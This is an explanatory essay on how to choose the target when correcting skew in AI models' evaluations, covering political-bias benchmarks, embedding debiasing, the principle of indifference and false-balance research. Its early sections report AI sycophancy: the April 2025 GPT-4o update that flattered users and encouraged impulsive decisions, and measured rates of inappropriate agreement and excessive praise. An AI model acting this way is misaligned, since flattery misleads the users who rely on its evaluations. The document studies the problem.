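# Choosing the Target When Correcting a Skew in an AI Model's Evaluations

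## What a skewed evaluation is, and why correcting it requires a target

Evaluative skew is a systematic gap between an AI model's evaluations of some class of things and the evaluations it ought to give. These models are mostly large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which are trained to predict the next word in large amounts of text and then trained further to act as assistants. People often ask them for evaluations. A chatbot may call nearly every user's business plan promising, rate one political party's arguments above the other's whatever the topic, or dismiss a treatment that doctors use every day. It may express its evaluation as a score out of ten or only through how warmly it words a paragraph.

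Skew is systematic, which distinguishes it from noise. A model that overrates some essays and underrates others in no pattern is unreliable, but averaging enough of its ratings reduces the error, whereas averaging does not remove skew. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022) distinguishes bias from random error on the same basis.

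"Ought to give" is the harder half of the definition. Anyone can find out how a model rates a treatment by asking it a few hundred times, but asking it more times won't show how it should rate the treatment.

### Where skews come from

Some skew comes from the training text. Resnik (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, argues that harmful biases are unavoidable in language models as developers now build them. Developers train a language model to match the probabilities of human writing as closely as it can. To do this well, the model has to learn whatever shapes that writing. That includes grammar and everyday physics, but also racial stereotypes and misinformation that people treat as fact, and nothing in the training distinguishes the harmful patterns from the useful ones.

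Resnik gives three statements about nurses, all true in the United States today. Nurses work in healthcare, which is part of what the word means. They tend to wear blue at work, which is not part of the definition but is acceptable to use as a clue. They are also likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion, but a guest who used that statistic to assume that a woman in a dress was a nurse would be behaving badly. To a language model, all three are the same kind of thing, patterns in which words occur together. Since the third statement is accurate, a correction that aimed only at accuracy would leave it in place.

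Resnik prints his reviewers' objections and answers them. He concedes that he has no proof that models fail to encode the distinctions he cares about. His conclusion depends on models learning from a huge, largely unselected mass of text, and he allows that carefully chosen material might produce less bias. He also found surprisingly few systematic studies of actual harm outside the laboratory. His argument is a good reason to expect skews in general, but it doesn't establish the size, or even the direction, of a skew on a particular subject.

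Human raters are another source of skew. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score or compare a model's answers, and developers train the model toward the answers people preferred. Resnik objects that this replaces the poorly understood biases of an enormous number of writers with those of a much smaller number of raters, whom the developers choose and instruct. The training also keeps the model close to its earlier version to preserve what it has learned, so some of the old biases remain.

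In a well-known case from April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which probably amplified this behavior. Trials with a small number of users had gone well, and OpenAI launched the update even though a few expert testers had felt that something was off. It began to withdraw the update three days after the rollout finished.

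*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reports a limited overall preference for agreeable answers in three collections of human preferences. The share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in a dataset from paid crowdworkers, 8.6 in votes from users of a public comparison site and 1.5 in a dataset from annotators in five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three, and much of the preference for agreement occurred where the user was right. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, voters on the public site favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while the five-country annotators leaned slightly against it.

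Developers also write down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI says in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it starts from the principles and instructions in its Model Spec. Such instructions can skew a model without anyone intending it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a second language model turn values such as supportiveness and empathy into grading criteria, then trained a small model against those criteria. The trained model agreed inappropriately 2.95 points more often when the criteria emphasized the value than when they de-emphasized it. The effect was modest, and the team had deliberately picked values likely to produce it; randomly picked values moved inappropriate agreement in both directions. Information about the user had a larger effect. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points.

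### Skew relative to what?

Laboratories have an established way of handling systematic error. NIST's *Bias*, an entry in a lexicon for forensic science, defines it as the difference between the mean of several measurements and a known true value. In practice the true value may be unknown, but University of Tartu's *Precision, trueness, accuracy*, a page of course material, explains that a laboratory needs only a reference value, which has some uncertainty of its own, usually small.

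No certified sample exists for checking an AI model's evaluation of a diet or a tax policy, so somebody has to choose a reference. That reference is the target, the value or distribution of values toward which a correction moves the model's evaluations.

The choice of target can settle whether there is a skew at all. In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, Danks and London (2017) define bias as deviation from a standard and imagine a self-driving car that learned only from Pittsburgh traffic. The car may have no statistical bias relative to driving in Pittsburgh, but it is biased relative to driving across the United States, where its makers mean to sell it. They also describe developers who deliberately use unrepresentative data because representative data would reflect an unjust world. These developers make a system statistically biased so that it will be unbiased by a moral standard.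 Danks and London argue that anyone who calls an algorithm biased should say which standard they are using.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly develops the same thought into a general theory that defines bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, notes that this explains why arguments about bias repeat without resolution, because the two sides are often applying different norms. Johnson defends a rival account that treats "bias" as a neutral term for whatever lets a mind or machine settle on one conclusion when the evidence fits several. Human vision, for example, assumes that light comes from above. Some biases are useful on this view, so deciding whether to correct one requires a separate norm.

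A reviewer of Kelly's *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects to his account with the example of a basketball referee who always mistakes one kind of foul for another, equally often against both teams. The referee departs from the rules systematically, yet most people would call him incompetent rather than biased. Evaluative skew is broader than bias in that everyday sense and includes the referee's error, because a patterned error needs correcting whether or not it favours anybody. The reviewer's other objection matters more here. People who once believed that the sun goes round the earth were following the evidence they had, and it seems wrong to call them biased. If so, a model that rates a treatment exactly as the available evidence warrants has no skew to correct, even if the treatment later turns out to be useless.

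### The arithmetic of a correction

Call the model's rating m and the target t. The skew is m − t, positive when the model rates too high and negative when it rates too low. A correction of strength λ, a number from 0 to 1, produces the new rating

m − λ(m − t).

At λ = 0 the rating stays the same, at λ = 0.5 it moves halfway to the target, and at λ = 1 it equals the target.

Three kinds of target are common. A zero target means no lean, which can mean a midpoint rating, equal treatment of two sides (which tests of political even-handedness measure) or no difference between groups. A consensus target is the pooled judgment of people who count as experts. An evidence-weighted prior combines what was plausible beforehand with the available evidence, weighting each by its reliability.

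Suppose the model rates a treatment +0.3 on a scale from −1 (harmful) to +1 (highly effective). The midpoint of the scale is 0, experts rate the treatment +0.7 on average, and the evidence, together with prior knowledge, supports a rating of +0.5.

| Target | t | Skew, m − t | Rating after λ = 0.5 | Rating after λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | +0.3 | +0.15 | 0 |
| Consensus | +0.7 | −0.4 | +0.5 | +0.7 |
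| Evidence-weighted prior | +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.4 | +0.5 |

The model's rating of the treatment is too high if the target is zero, but too low under either of the other two targets. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the target, as does its size, and measuring m more precisely wouldn't settle which target to use. Correcting cautiously doesn't help much, because even a weak correction toward the wrong target can move the rating in the wrong direction. The corrected rating also doesn't show which target was used, since half a correction toward the experts and a full correction toward the evidence both end at +0.5.

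Researchers already use measures of nearly this form. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) score a chatbot's flattery as the praise in an answer minus the praise warranted. They set negative results to zero, so the score measures only overpraise. Warranted praise, their version of t, depends on how good the user's contribution was and how much one would expect of that user. For example, getting a simple sum right warrants some enthusiasm if the user is a five-year-old, but not if the user is an engineer.

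The authors acknowledge that such a standard is a value judgment, so they made it adjustable. They also tested it with two outsiders, American schoolteachers with more than 30 years in the classroom. On Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, the teachers scored 0.58 with each other and an average of 0.45 with the authors. People can recognise excessive praise, then, but they draw the line in somewhat different places, so t depends on whose line is used.

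### One shift for everything, or a correction for each case

If a model rates treatments 0.2 too high on average, a developer could subtract 0.2 from every rating. This uniform shift can go wrong even when everyone agrees on the target.

Suppose there are two treatments. The model rates the first +0.6 when it should rate it +0.1, and the second +0.4 when it should rate it +0.5. The skews are +0.5 and −0.1, which average +0.2. The uniform shift subtracts 0.2 from both ratings, making them +0.4 and +0.2. The skews are now +0.3 and −0.3, so the average skew is zero and a summary chart would show no problem. But the second treatment's rating, which was nearly right, is now three times as far off as before. The total error is still 0.6, now split evenly between the two treatments. The worse treatment also still ranks above the better one, because subtracting the same number from every rating doesn't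 change their order.

A case-by-case correction applies the formula to each item with its own t. Even at half strength, it would give +0.35 and +0.45, putting the two treatments in the right order. But somebody has to supply a target for every item, whereas the uniform shift needed only an average.

Real skews are uneven enough that a uniform correction can fail. Vennemeyer and colleagues found excessive praise in 41.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's moral-reasoning answers, compared with 1.3% in economics and 0.3% in chemistry. Cutting praise by the same amount everywhere would remove deserved encouragement from the chemistry answers and might still leave too much praise in the moral-reasoning ones.

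Statistics can help to tell the two situations apart. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a hypothetical researcher, Florence, who marks 100 answers from 1 to 10 and then has a language model mark the same ones. A regression with a single term for the grader estimates how much higher or lower the model marks overall, which is the part a uniform shift could remove. Further terms for each pairing of grader and answer capture disagreements about particular answers, which need individual attention. The data are simulated, so the example demonstrates the method but doesn't show how common either pattern is. It also takes Florence's marks as the reference, so if she is a harsh marker, a fair model will look lenient.

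### Calibration and base rates

Some evaluations are probabilities, which can be checked against events. A model is calibrated if the claims it gives probability p turn out true a fraction p of the time. For example, about 70% of the treatments it gives a 70% chance of working should work. This check needs outcomes that people can eventually observe, so it suits forecasts about drug trials better than opinions about poems. It doesn't apply directly to a rating like +0.3, which isn't a probability until someone defines what would count as its coming true.

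The base rate is how common an outcome is across a group of cases. If 30 of every 100 new treatments work, the base rate is 30%, which is a sensible first estimate for a treatment when nothing else is known about it. An evidence-weighted prior often starts from the base rate. A model that answered "30%" for every treatment would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between them.

Matching the base rate on average is a much weaker condition than calibration. Suppose a model gives 50 treatments a 50% chance of working and another 50 a 10% chance, so its average forecast is 30%. If 20 of the first group and 10 of the second work, the overall rate is also 30%. But the forecasts were too high for the first group, where 40% worked, and too low for the second, where 20% did. Shifting every forecast by the same amount can't correct this, because the average was already right.

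## Correcting toward zero

Most work on zero targets concerns politics, where developers want chatbots that favour neither side. In this setting, "no lean" can mean at least four things: that the model gives a proposal a midpoint rating, neither agreeing nor disagreeing; that it argues as well for a proposal as against it when given mirrored requests; that users see no slant in its answers; or that its answers fall at the centre of a country's party system.

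On the death penalty for murder, a model at the midpoint takes no position. A model that treats mirrored requests equally may write a fierce essay against executions if it would write an equally good one in favour. Whether users see a slant depends on who they are. The centre of the party system also differs between the United States and Sweden. Sweden's constitution bans the death penalty, and its parties don't fight over it.

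### The case for zero

A target of zero is easy to test. To see whether a model treats two parties alike, a developer can have a program send it thousands of matching requests and compare the answers. Checking whether the model is right about a tax policy is harder, because it requires working out what the policy does, and economists may have argued about that for decades.

Correcting toward zero also doesn't require deciding who is right. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, argues in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that contested political issues have no ground truth that would make one answer the unbiased one. People can agree on how often courts convict the innocent and still disagree about the death penalty because they have different values.

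A zero target also limits the developer's influence. A few companies supply most of the chatbots people use, and Hall et al. estimate from a survey that one in five Americans already asks ChatGPT about politics. If each company moved its model toward the answers it believed correct, a small number of executives would influence the opinions of millions of voters. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) argues that a chatbot fails to respect its users' independence if it argues more persuasively for one side or refuses to engage with some arguments.

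Hall compares this with the Fairness Doctrine of 1949, which required licensed American broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views, partly because frequencies were limited. Critics complained that broadcasters avoided controversial subjects so that they wouldn't have to give airtime to every opposing view. The regulator repealed the rule in 1987. A chatbot can avoid controversial subjects too, by refusing to answer or by saying only that the matter is complex.

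### Anthropic's paired-prompt test

Anthropic's test measures whether a model treats mirrored requests equally. The testers write two requests on the same contested topic from opposing political sides. One pair concerns Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. The full set has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, across nine types of task. Some requests are for a persuasive essay, others for a story, a joke, an assessment of the evidence or the model's own opinion. Each request is a single short message, and the testers evaluate only the first reply.

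A second model, the grader, then rates the two replies on three measures. The main one, even-handedness, depends on whether the replies have similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score. The grader also checks whether each reply acknowledges the opposing view and whether the model refused. For the main results, the grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also graded its own answers.

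If q₁ and q₂ are the qualities of the two replies, the target for even-handedness is

q₁ − q₂ = 0.

A pair of essays can meet the target of zero skew whether both are excellent or both are mediocre. The target also doesn't depend on the evidence, so when the evidence favours one side, a model can meet the target by padding the weaker case, which produces false balance.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported even-handedness scores of 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for xAI's Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Anthropic treats the top four as roughly equal. The test conditions differed, because Claude ran with its system prompt, standing instructions that told it to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one.

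The other two measures rank the models differently. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of replies, Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, Grok 4 in 34% and Llama 4 in 31%. Gemini and GPT-5 acknowledged them less often than these four, although Gemini had the best score for even-handedness. Llama 4 refused most often, at 9%.

Anthropic checked the grader by having other models grade some of the same replies. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 92% of the time and with Opus 4.1 94% of the time on whether a pair of replies was even-handed. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. The models agreed more often than the humans did, but that could be because they share a blind spot.

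The Claude and GPT-5 graders differed most on Llama 4. According to an appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, staff read the disputed replies and found that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked, for example by only noting that people have different perspectives on a complex issue. GPT-5 also passed some pairs in which both replies were helpful but one was clearly more persuasive. Claude marked such pairs as uneven. Both graders had the same written instructions, so even with a definition as specific as Anthropic's, two graders can place zero skew at different points.

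By April 2026 the scores had hardly moved. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With most leading models this close to the top, the test can still detect a model that gets worse, but it does little to show which of the good ones is best. Anthropic also lists other limits. The topics are mainly American, every pair counts equally however much voters care about it, and fewer models will pass as testers add dimensions.

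### Three other measures

Hall, Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer of Stanford had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of answers that 24 models from eight companies gave to 30 political questions (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in all eight companies' models and Democrats in seven. People saw four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's. On average, Google's and DeepSeek's models were rated indistinguishable from neutral. Models from xAI, whose owner Elon Musk promotes them as an antidote to "woke" AI, ranked second for left slant. When the team repeated the study in late summer 2025, xAI's Grok ranked first.

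Instructing a model to be neutral made its answers seem less biased and better. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave unslanted answers the highest marks for quality, so a company that corrects toward perceived neutrality isn't obviously losing its users' goodwill. But the model became neutral partly by using more words like "complex" and "balance", and Hall concedes that how neutral an answer looks doesn't establish whether it is correct.

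The zero point also depends on whose perception counts. Republicans consistently saw more left slant than Democrats did, so an answer that seems neutral to the average Democrat still seems left-leaning to the average Republican. Averaging over a representative sample weights each group by its size, so the zero would shift if the electorate changed.

Hall also objects to companies using their own models as graders. He and his co-authors found that models' ratings of slant often differ from people's. This finding is a good reason for caution about Anthropic's test, but it doesn't refute the test, because Anthropic's grader compares the effort in two replies and doesn't rate either one on a left-right scale.

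The Washington Post used a simpler method in June 2026. Its journalists asked six models political questions and sorted the answers by whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that 80% of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments, as did 70% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's, 50% of Arya's, 43% of Claude Opus 4.8's, 40% of Grok 4.3's and 7% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Arya is a chatbot that the right-wing platform Gab says it built on "conservative principles". The other 93% of Gemini's answers gave both sides.

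Gemini is almost perfect on this measure. For example, when the journalists asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, only Gemini offered an argument in favour, which was that expansion could strengthen the economy. The Decoder objects that the right-leaning position on some topics conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights, so giving only the left-leaning position on them may not be a fault.

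In the largest of these studies, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues collected texts from six models in the weeks before Sweden's September 2026 election. They combined 107 policy proposals, most of them from online questionnaires that help Swedish voters find a party, with 77 writing tasks such as speeches, letters and social media posts. Each combination had a neutral, a positive and a negative wording, which made 148,302 requests across the six models. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the texts into five classes, from wholly for the proposal (+2) to wholly against it (−2), and recorded refusals separately. People had not yet finished checking a sample of its classifications.

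With neutral wording, GPT wrote mostly balanced text on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok did so on 9, and on 50 it mostly wrote text that only supported the proposal. No model mostly opposed any proposal, but this may reflect how the requests were worded rather than a strong tendency to agree. The paper's own example of a neutral request is for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, and a writer given that request will naturally argue for the euro.

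The team then measured the distance between each model's average position and that of each of the eight parties in parliament. The Social Democrats were nearest to all six models, but the differences between parties were not statistically significant. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bruinsma says the models often end up near the middle of Swedish politics.

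The study's distance measure makes this hard to interpret. The questionnaires record every party's position as −2, −1, +1 or +2, never 0. A model that scored 0 on everything would be between 1 and 2 points from every party, and nearest to the party with the fewest answers of −2 or +2. All the distances in the study fall within that range, between 1.45 and 1.92. So GPT could be close to the Social Democrats because it agrees with them, or because it rarely takes a side and they often answer −1 or +1.

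### Passing one test and failing another

| Company | Even-handedness on paired prompts, 2025 | Slant that Americans perceived, early 2025 | Answers with only left-leaning arguments, 2026 | Swedish proposals with mostly balanced text, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | Strongest to the left | 80% (GPT-5.5) | 77 of 107 |
| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | None on average | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 43 of 107 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
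| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | Second strongest to the left | 40% (Grok 4.3) | 9 of 107 (Grok 4.3) |

OpenAI's models were the most one-sided in the Washington Post's test and the most balanced in the Swedish one. Grok was nearly perfect on paired prompts, yet Americans saw it as clearly left-leaning. The tests used different model versions, so changes in the models could explain some of this. But Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness on the paired-prompt test and still wrote mostly wholly supportive text on 27 of the Swedish proposals. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96% and did the same on 21.

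Part of the explanation is that a mirrored request specifies which side to argue, while an open question doesn't. Suppose a model answers yes whenever someone asks whether the rich should pay more tax, but writes equally good essays for and against when asked for an essay. It would pass on every pair of essays and fail on every open question. The Swedish data fit this pattern. The models followed explicit instructions to argue for a proposal at least 83% of the time and against one at least 97% of the time, whatever they wrote by default.

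The same difference could explain Gemini's odd record. Gemini seldom mentioned the other side in Anthropic's test, where half the requests were for one party's case and half for its opponent's, but it nearly always did when the Washington Post asked open-ended questions. Both could be reasonable responses to what the user had asked.

The country where a model is tested matters too. The Washington Post's test and the Swedish one both included Grok 4.3. In the American test, it gave left-only answers more often than right-only ones. In the Swedish test, it was to the right of the other models on migration, crime and gender, and about equally close to the Social Democrats and to the Moderates, the prime minister's centre-right party. On transgender rights, however, its answers leaned right in both countries.

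Averages can also hide a lean. Bruinsma and colleagues point out that a position near zero can come from many balanced texts or from partisan ones that cancel out. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok wrote 25 balanced texts, 12 in favour and 37 against. Its score of −0.46 looks mildly negative, but about two thirds of the texts took a side.

Skews can also cancel across users. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a Princeton study in which 160 Americans asked their own ChatGPT accounts about the midterm elections, with the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations switched on and then off. With memory on, the answers moved slightly toward each user's own party. The results are preliminary, and the shift was tiny, about a tenth of a standard deviation. A leftward shift for Democrats and an equal rightward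 shift for Republicans would average to zero, so a test that pooled all the users would miss both.

### An early attempt to remove a lean

Researchers had already found a version of this problem in word embeddings, an older technology that represents each word as a list of a few hundred numbers. A program learns the numbers from a large body of text, so that words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. Each list corresponds to an arrow, or vector, in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

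Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied an embedding trained on Google News articles. They took pairs such as "she" and "he" or "woman" and "man", and found a direction in the space that captured most of the difference between the words in each pair. Call this direction g, a vector of length 1. The gender lean of any other word w is its component along that direction, w·g. For words that have no gender by definition, such as "nurse" and "programmer", they subtracted it:

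w′ = w − (w·g)g.

"Man Is to Computer Programmer as Woman Is to Homemaker?" (Bolukbasi et al., 2016) describes a full-strength correction toward a target of zero. It removes the gender component from the vectors of gender-neutral words, so that w′·g = 0, where w′ is the corrected vector and g is the gender direction. The method keeps the gender of words like "grandmother" but adjusts such pairs so that a word like "babysit" is as close to "grandmother" as to "grandfather". Crowdworkers judged the embedding's analogies of the form "he is to X as she is to Y", and the share that most workers called stereotyped fell from 19% to 6% after the correction.

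Three years later, Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested how much gender skew remained after correction. They took the 500 words that leaned most toward men in the original embedding and the 500 that leaned most toward women, then used a program to sort the corrected versions into two groups by similarity alone. The groups matched the original lean for about 93% of the words. In a second experiment, a program trained on 1,000 corrected words predicted the original lean of 4,000 others with 89% accuracy.

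The correction had worked as designed, and "nurse" no longer leaned toward "she". But it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", because other words that had leaned the same way had moved with it. Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the lean along g was only one symptom of the bias. They showed that a zero on the corrected measure is poor evidence of a zero on other measures. Their experiments didn't examine whether the remaining bias does harm, which depends on what someone builds with the embedding.

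### Why there is no natural zero

It isn't even clear where zero is. The usual defence of the midpoint is that it suits a model with no information either way. This relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to all possibilities when there is no reason to prefer one to another. John Maynard Keynes named the principle and explained what is wrong with it in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921).

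Suppose a model has no information about a new treatment. If the possibilities are that the treatment helps or that it doesn't, treating them as equally likely gives a probability of 1/2 that it helps. If they are that it helps, does nothing or does harm, the probability is 1/3. The model has the same information in both cases, so the difference comes only from how the possibilities are listed.

Keynes's example was a man who comes from an unknown country. If we know nothing about the countries' populations, the principle of indifference makes him equally likely to come from France, Great Britain, or Ireland, so he is twice as likely to come from the British Isles as from France. But if we had started by comparing France with the British Isles, the two would have been equally likely. Keynes proposed using the principle only for options that can't be split into further options of the same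 kind.

That helps with countries but not with quantities, which can always be split further. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand illustrated the difficulty in 1889 with a line drawn at random across a circle. He asked how likely the line is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside. If one end of the line is fixed and the other falls at random on the circumference, the probability is 1/3. If the line crosses a radius at right angles, at a random distance from the centre, the probability is 1/2. If the line's midpoint falls at random inside the circle, the probability is 1/4. The physicist E. T. Jaynes argued in 1973 that the problem has a right answer, 1/2, because only that answer stays the same when someone moves or resizes the circle. But his argument depends on the circle's symmetries, and a treatment or a tax policy rarely has comparable ones.

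Correcting toward the midpoint of a scale has the same problem. Suppose patients recover from an illness in 10 to 20 days, and a model has no information about where in that range the average falls. The midpoint is 15 days. But a doctor could equally well measure the speed of recovery, which is between 1/20 and 1/10 of the illness per day. The midpoint of that range is 3/40 per day, which corresponds to about 13.3 days. The corrected model would therefore give patients a different estimate depending on which unit the developer had picked.

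In politics, the options on the list are the sides of a debate. Anthropic's test gives each topic two sides, which suits a country with two large parties. But Americans who argue about healthcare may want a single government insurer, a government plan that competes with private ones, or less government involvement. The case for less government involvement gets about half the answer if space is divided equally between the two parties, but a third if it is divided equally among the three positions.

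Sweden has eight parties in parliament. On the third legal gender, three were at +2, one at −1 and four at −2, on a scale from −2 to +2. The midpoint of the scale is 0, the average of the parties is −0.375, and their median is −1.5. The models other than Grok averaged +0.83, so a developer would have to lower that average by 0.83, 1.20 or 2.33 points to make it "neutral", depending on which of these centres was the target. Grok, the outlier, was closer than that average to all three centres. Weighting the parties by votes would give another centre.

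The party midpoint also differs between countries. Bruinsma and colleagues note that in a similar study of American issues every model was closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans, while in Sweden no model had a clear party preference. They suggest that this is because Swedish politics is further to the left. If so, a model could express the same views in both countries and need correcting in only one. A country may also have more than one midpoint. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes Danish research that placed political statements along two dimensions, and a model could be in the middle of one and far from the middle of the other.

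The midpoint also moves over time. The Social Democrats, Sweden's largest party, opposed joining NATO until May 2022 and then supported it. A developer who set the centre in 2021 and never updated it would have kept correcting models toward a position that the party had abandoned. Over longer periods the problem is also moral. In 1850 neither of the two large American parties proposed to abolish slavery, so a model at the midpoint between them would have accepted it. Hall acknowledges that neutrality can reinforce the status quo, and according to Harrison, he advises companies to decide which of their values are not negotiable. That decision requires them to judge who is right, which a zero target was supposed to make unnecessary.

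## Neutral answers that misled people

A developer who corrects toward zero doesn't have to judge who is right. That may be wise on a question like the death penalty. But when the evidence has largely settled a question, an answer that gives each side equal room can mislead the reader even if every sentence in it is true. This is called false balance, and most of the research on it concerns the news because journalists were producing it long before chatbots existed.

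### Balance in the newspapers

In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) measured how often American newspapers gave equal attention to competing views on the cause of global warming. They sampled 636 news stories about climate change published between 1988 and 2002 in four leading newspapers, including the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal. Of these, 340 dealt with whether people were contributing to global warming. Among those 340, 53% gave roughly equal attention to human causes and to the view that natural fluctuations explained all the warming. Another 35% presented both views but emphasised the human contribution, which came closest to the findings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. About 6% emphasised doubts about the human contribution, and another 6% left those doubts out.

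In 1988 and 1989 most stories had emphasised the human contribution to warming. Coverage became balanced in 1990, the year of the IPCC's first report. By then a small group of sceptics was attracting attention, and government officials had replaced scientists as reporters' most frequent source. The press moved toward the midpoint while scientists were growing more confident. Boykoff and Boykoff blame professional habit rather than political sympathy. A reporter on deadline can't check a climate model but can quote someone from each camp, and developers like a zero target for much the same reason.

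The study also covers 367 stories about what governments should do about warming, 78% of which balanced calls for urgent, compulsory measures against calls for cautious, voluntary ones. Boykoff and Boykoff count this as bias too, because the scientific bodies wanted compulsory action at once. Inkstain (2008), a blog, accepts that there was false balance about the science but objects that the paper confuses what the science says with what people ought to do. The objection is a good one, because whether to make emission cuts compulsory depends partly on who should bear the cost, and climate scientists have no special authority on that. The 53% is therefore much better evidence of false balance than the 78%.

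An earlier post, Inkstain's *The Media and Climate Change* (2005), notes that surveys had repeatedly shown that Americans accepted the scientific consensus on greenhouse gases, so perhaps the coverage hadn't misled them. Boykoff and Boykoff counted articles and didn't question readers, so their data can't show whether it did. Testing that requires giving different articles to different people.

Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, did that with the claim that vaccines cause autism. The claim had spread in Britain through this kind of reporting. According to *A dangerous balancing act*, science journalists mostly ignored the gastroenterologist Andrew Wakefield when he suggested in 1998 that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine might be linked to autism, because his evidence was weak. Anti-vaccine activists then took the story to journalists with no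 scientific training and urged them to report "both sides". By 2000, a tenth of British science stories were about the vaccine, and people who weren't science journalists had written more than 80% of them.

Dixon and Clarke randomly assigned 327 people to read one of four articles: one with claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, one with only the claims against, one with only the claims for, and one about something else. Readers of the balanced article were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism, and more of them believed that experts were divided. The article seems to have made readers less certain by leading them to think doctors disagreed. But the experimenters varied only the article, so the evidence that this belief lowered certainty is correlational.

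### Telling readers how the experts divide

An obvious fix is to quote both sides and add how many experts hold each view. Broadcasters have adopted versions of this. NPR, the American public radio network, told reporters in its 2012 ethics handbook to acknowledge when the evidence weighs heavily on one side. In 2014 the BBC's governing body asked BBC journalists to find out what scientists agreed on and make it clear to audiences, and the BBC ran workshops on false balance. Chatbots often do something similar, giving two views a paragraph each and then mentioning that most scientists hold the first.

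Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested this repair under favourable conditions by giving people the exact numbers. In one experiment, 393 Americans each saw a statement about economics and a table showing how a panel of leading economists had voted on it. Of the economists, 93% agreed and 2% disagreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, while 38% agreed and 36% disagreed that a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs. Some participants saw only the table, while others also read two short comments, one from an economist on each side.

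The comments made the economists seem less united on the issues where nearly all of them agreed, and made little difference on the issues where they were divided. People who read the comments were also less likely to think that economists agreed enough on the high-consensus issues to guide government policy. The effect on perceived agreement was small, with a partial eta squared of 0.028, meaning it explained about 3% of the variation that the study's other factors did not explain. Perceived agreement was no higher when the table came after the comments than when it came before.

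Koehler had already found the same pattern with films. Participants saw how many positive, mixed and negative reviews each of ten films had received, then estimated its overall score out of 100. Critics had loved five of the films and were divided on the rest. Adding an excerpt from the best review and one from the worst made participants distinguish less sharply between the two groups, by 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations in three versions of the experiment. The effect was largest in the version where participants had to rate each excerpt and so couldn't skip it.

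These effects look modest when measured in points. The average gap between good and mediocre films fell from 35.4 points to 34.3 in the first version, and from 35.1 to 30.5 in the third. People's general impression of the critics changed far more. When Koehler asked how much the reviewers had agreed, the kind of excerpts participants had seen, if any, accounted for 40% of the variation in their answers. They could still use the table to estimate a score, but they came away thinking that the critics often disagreed.

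Other evidence on the repair is more encouraging. Imundo and Rapp ran three experiments on climate change, which Northwestern University (2022) publicised as a warning against "bothsidesism". They found that a contrarian view lowered people's estimate of the scientific consensus even when it was presented with the consensus view, whether or not the contrarian was an expert. But participants who then read a statement about the weight of evidence showed no such drop, and some of their beliefs moved closer to the consensus.

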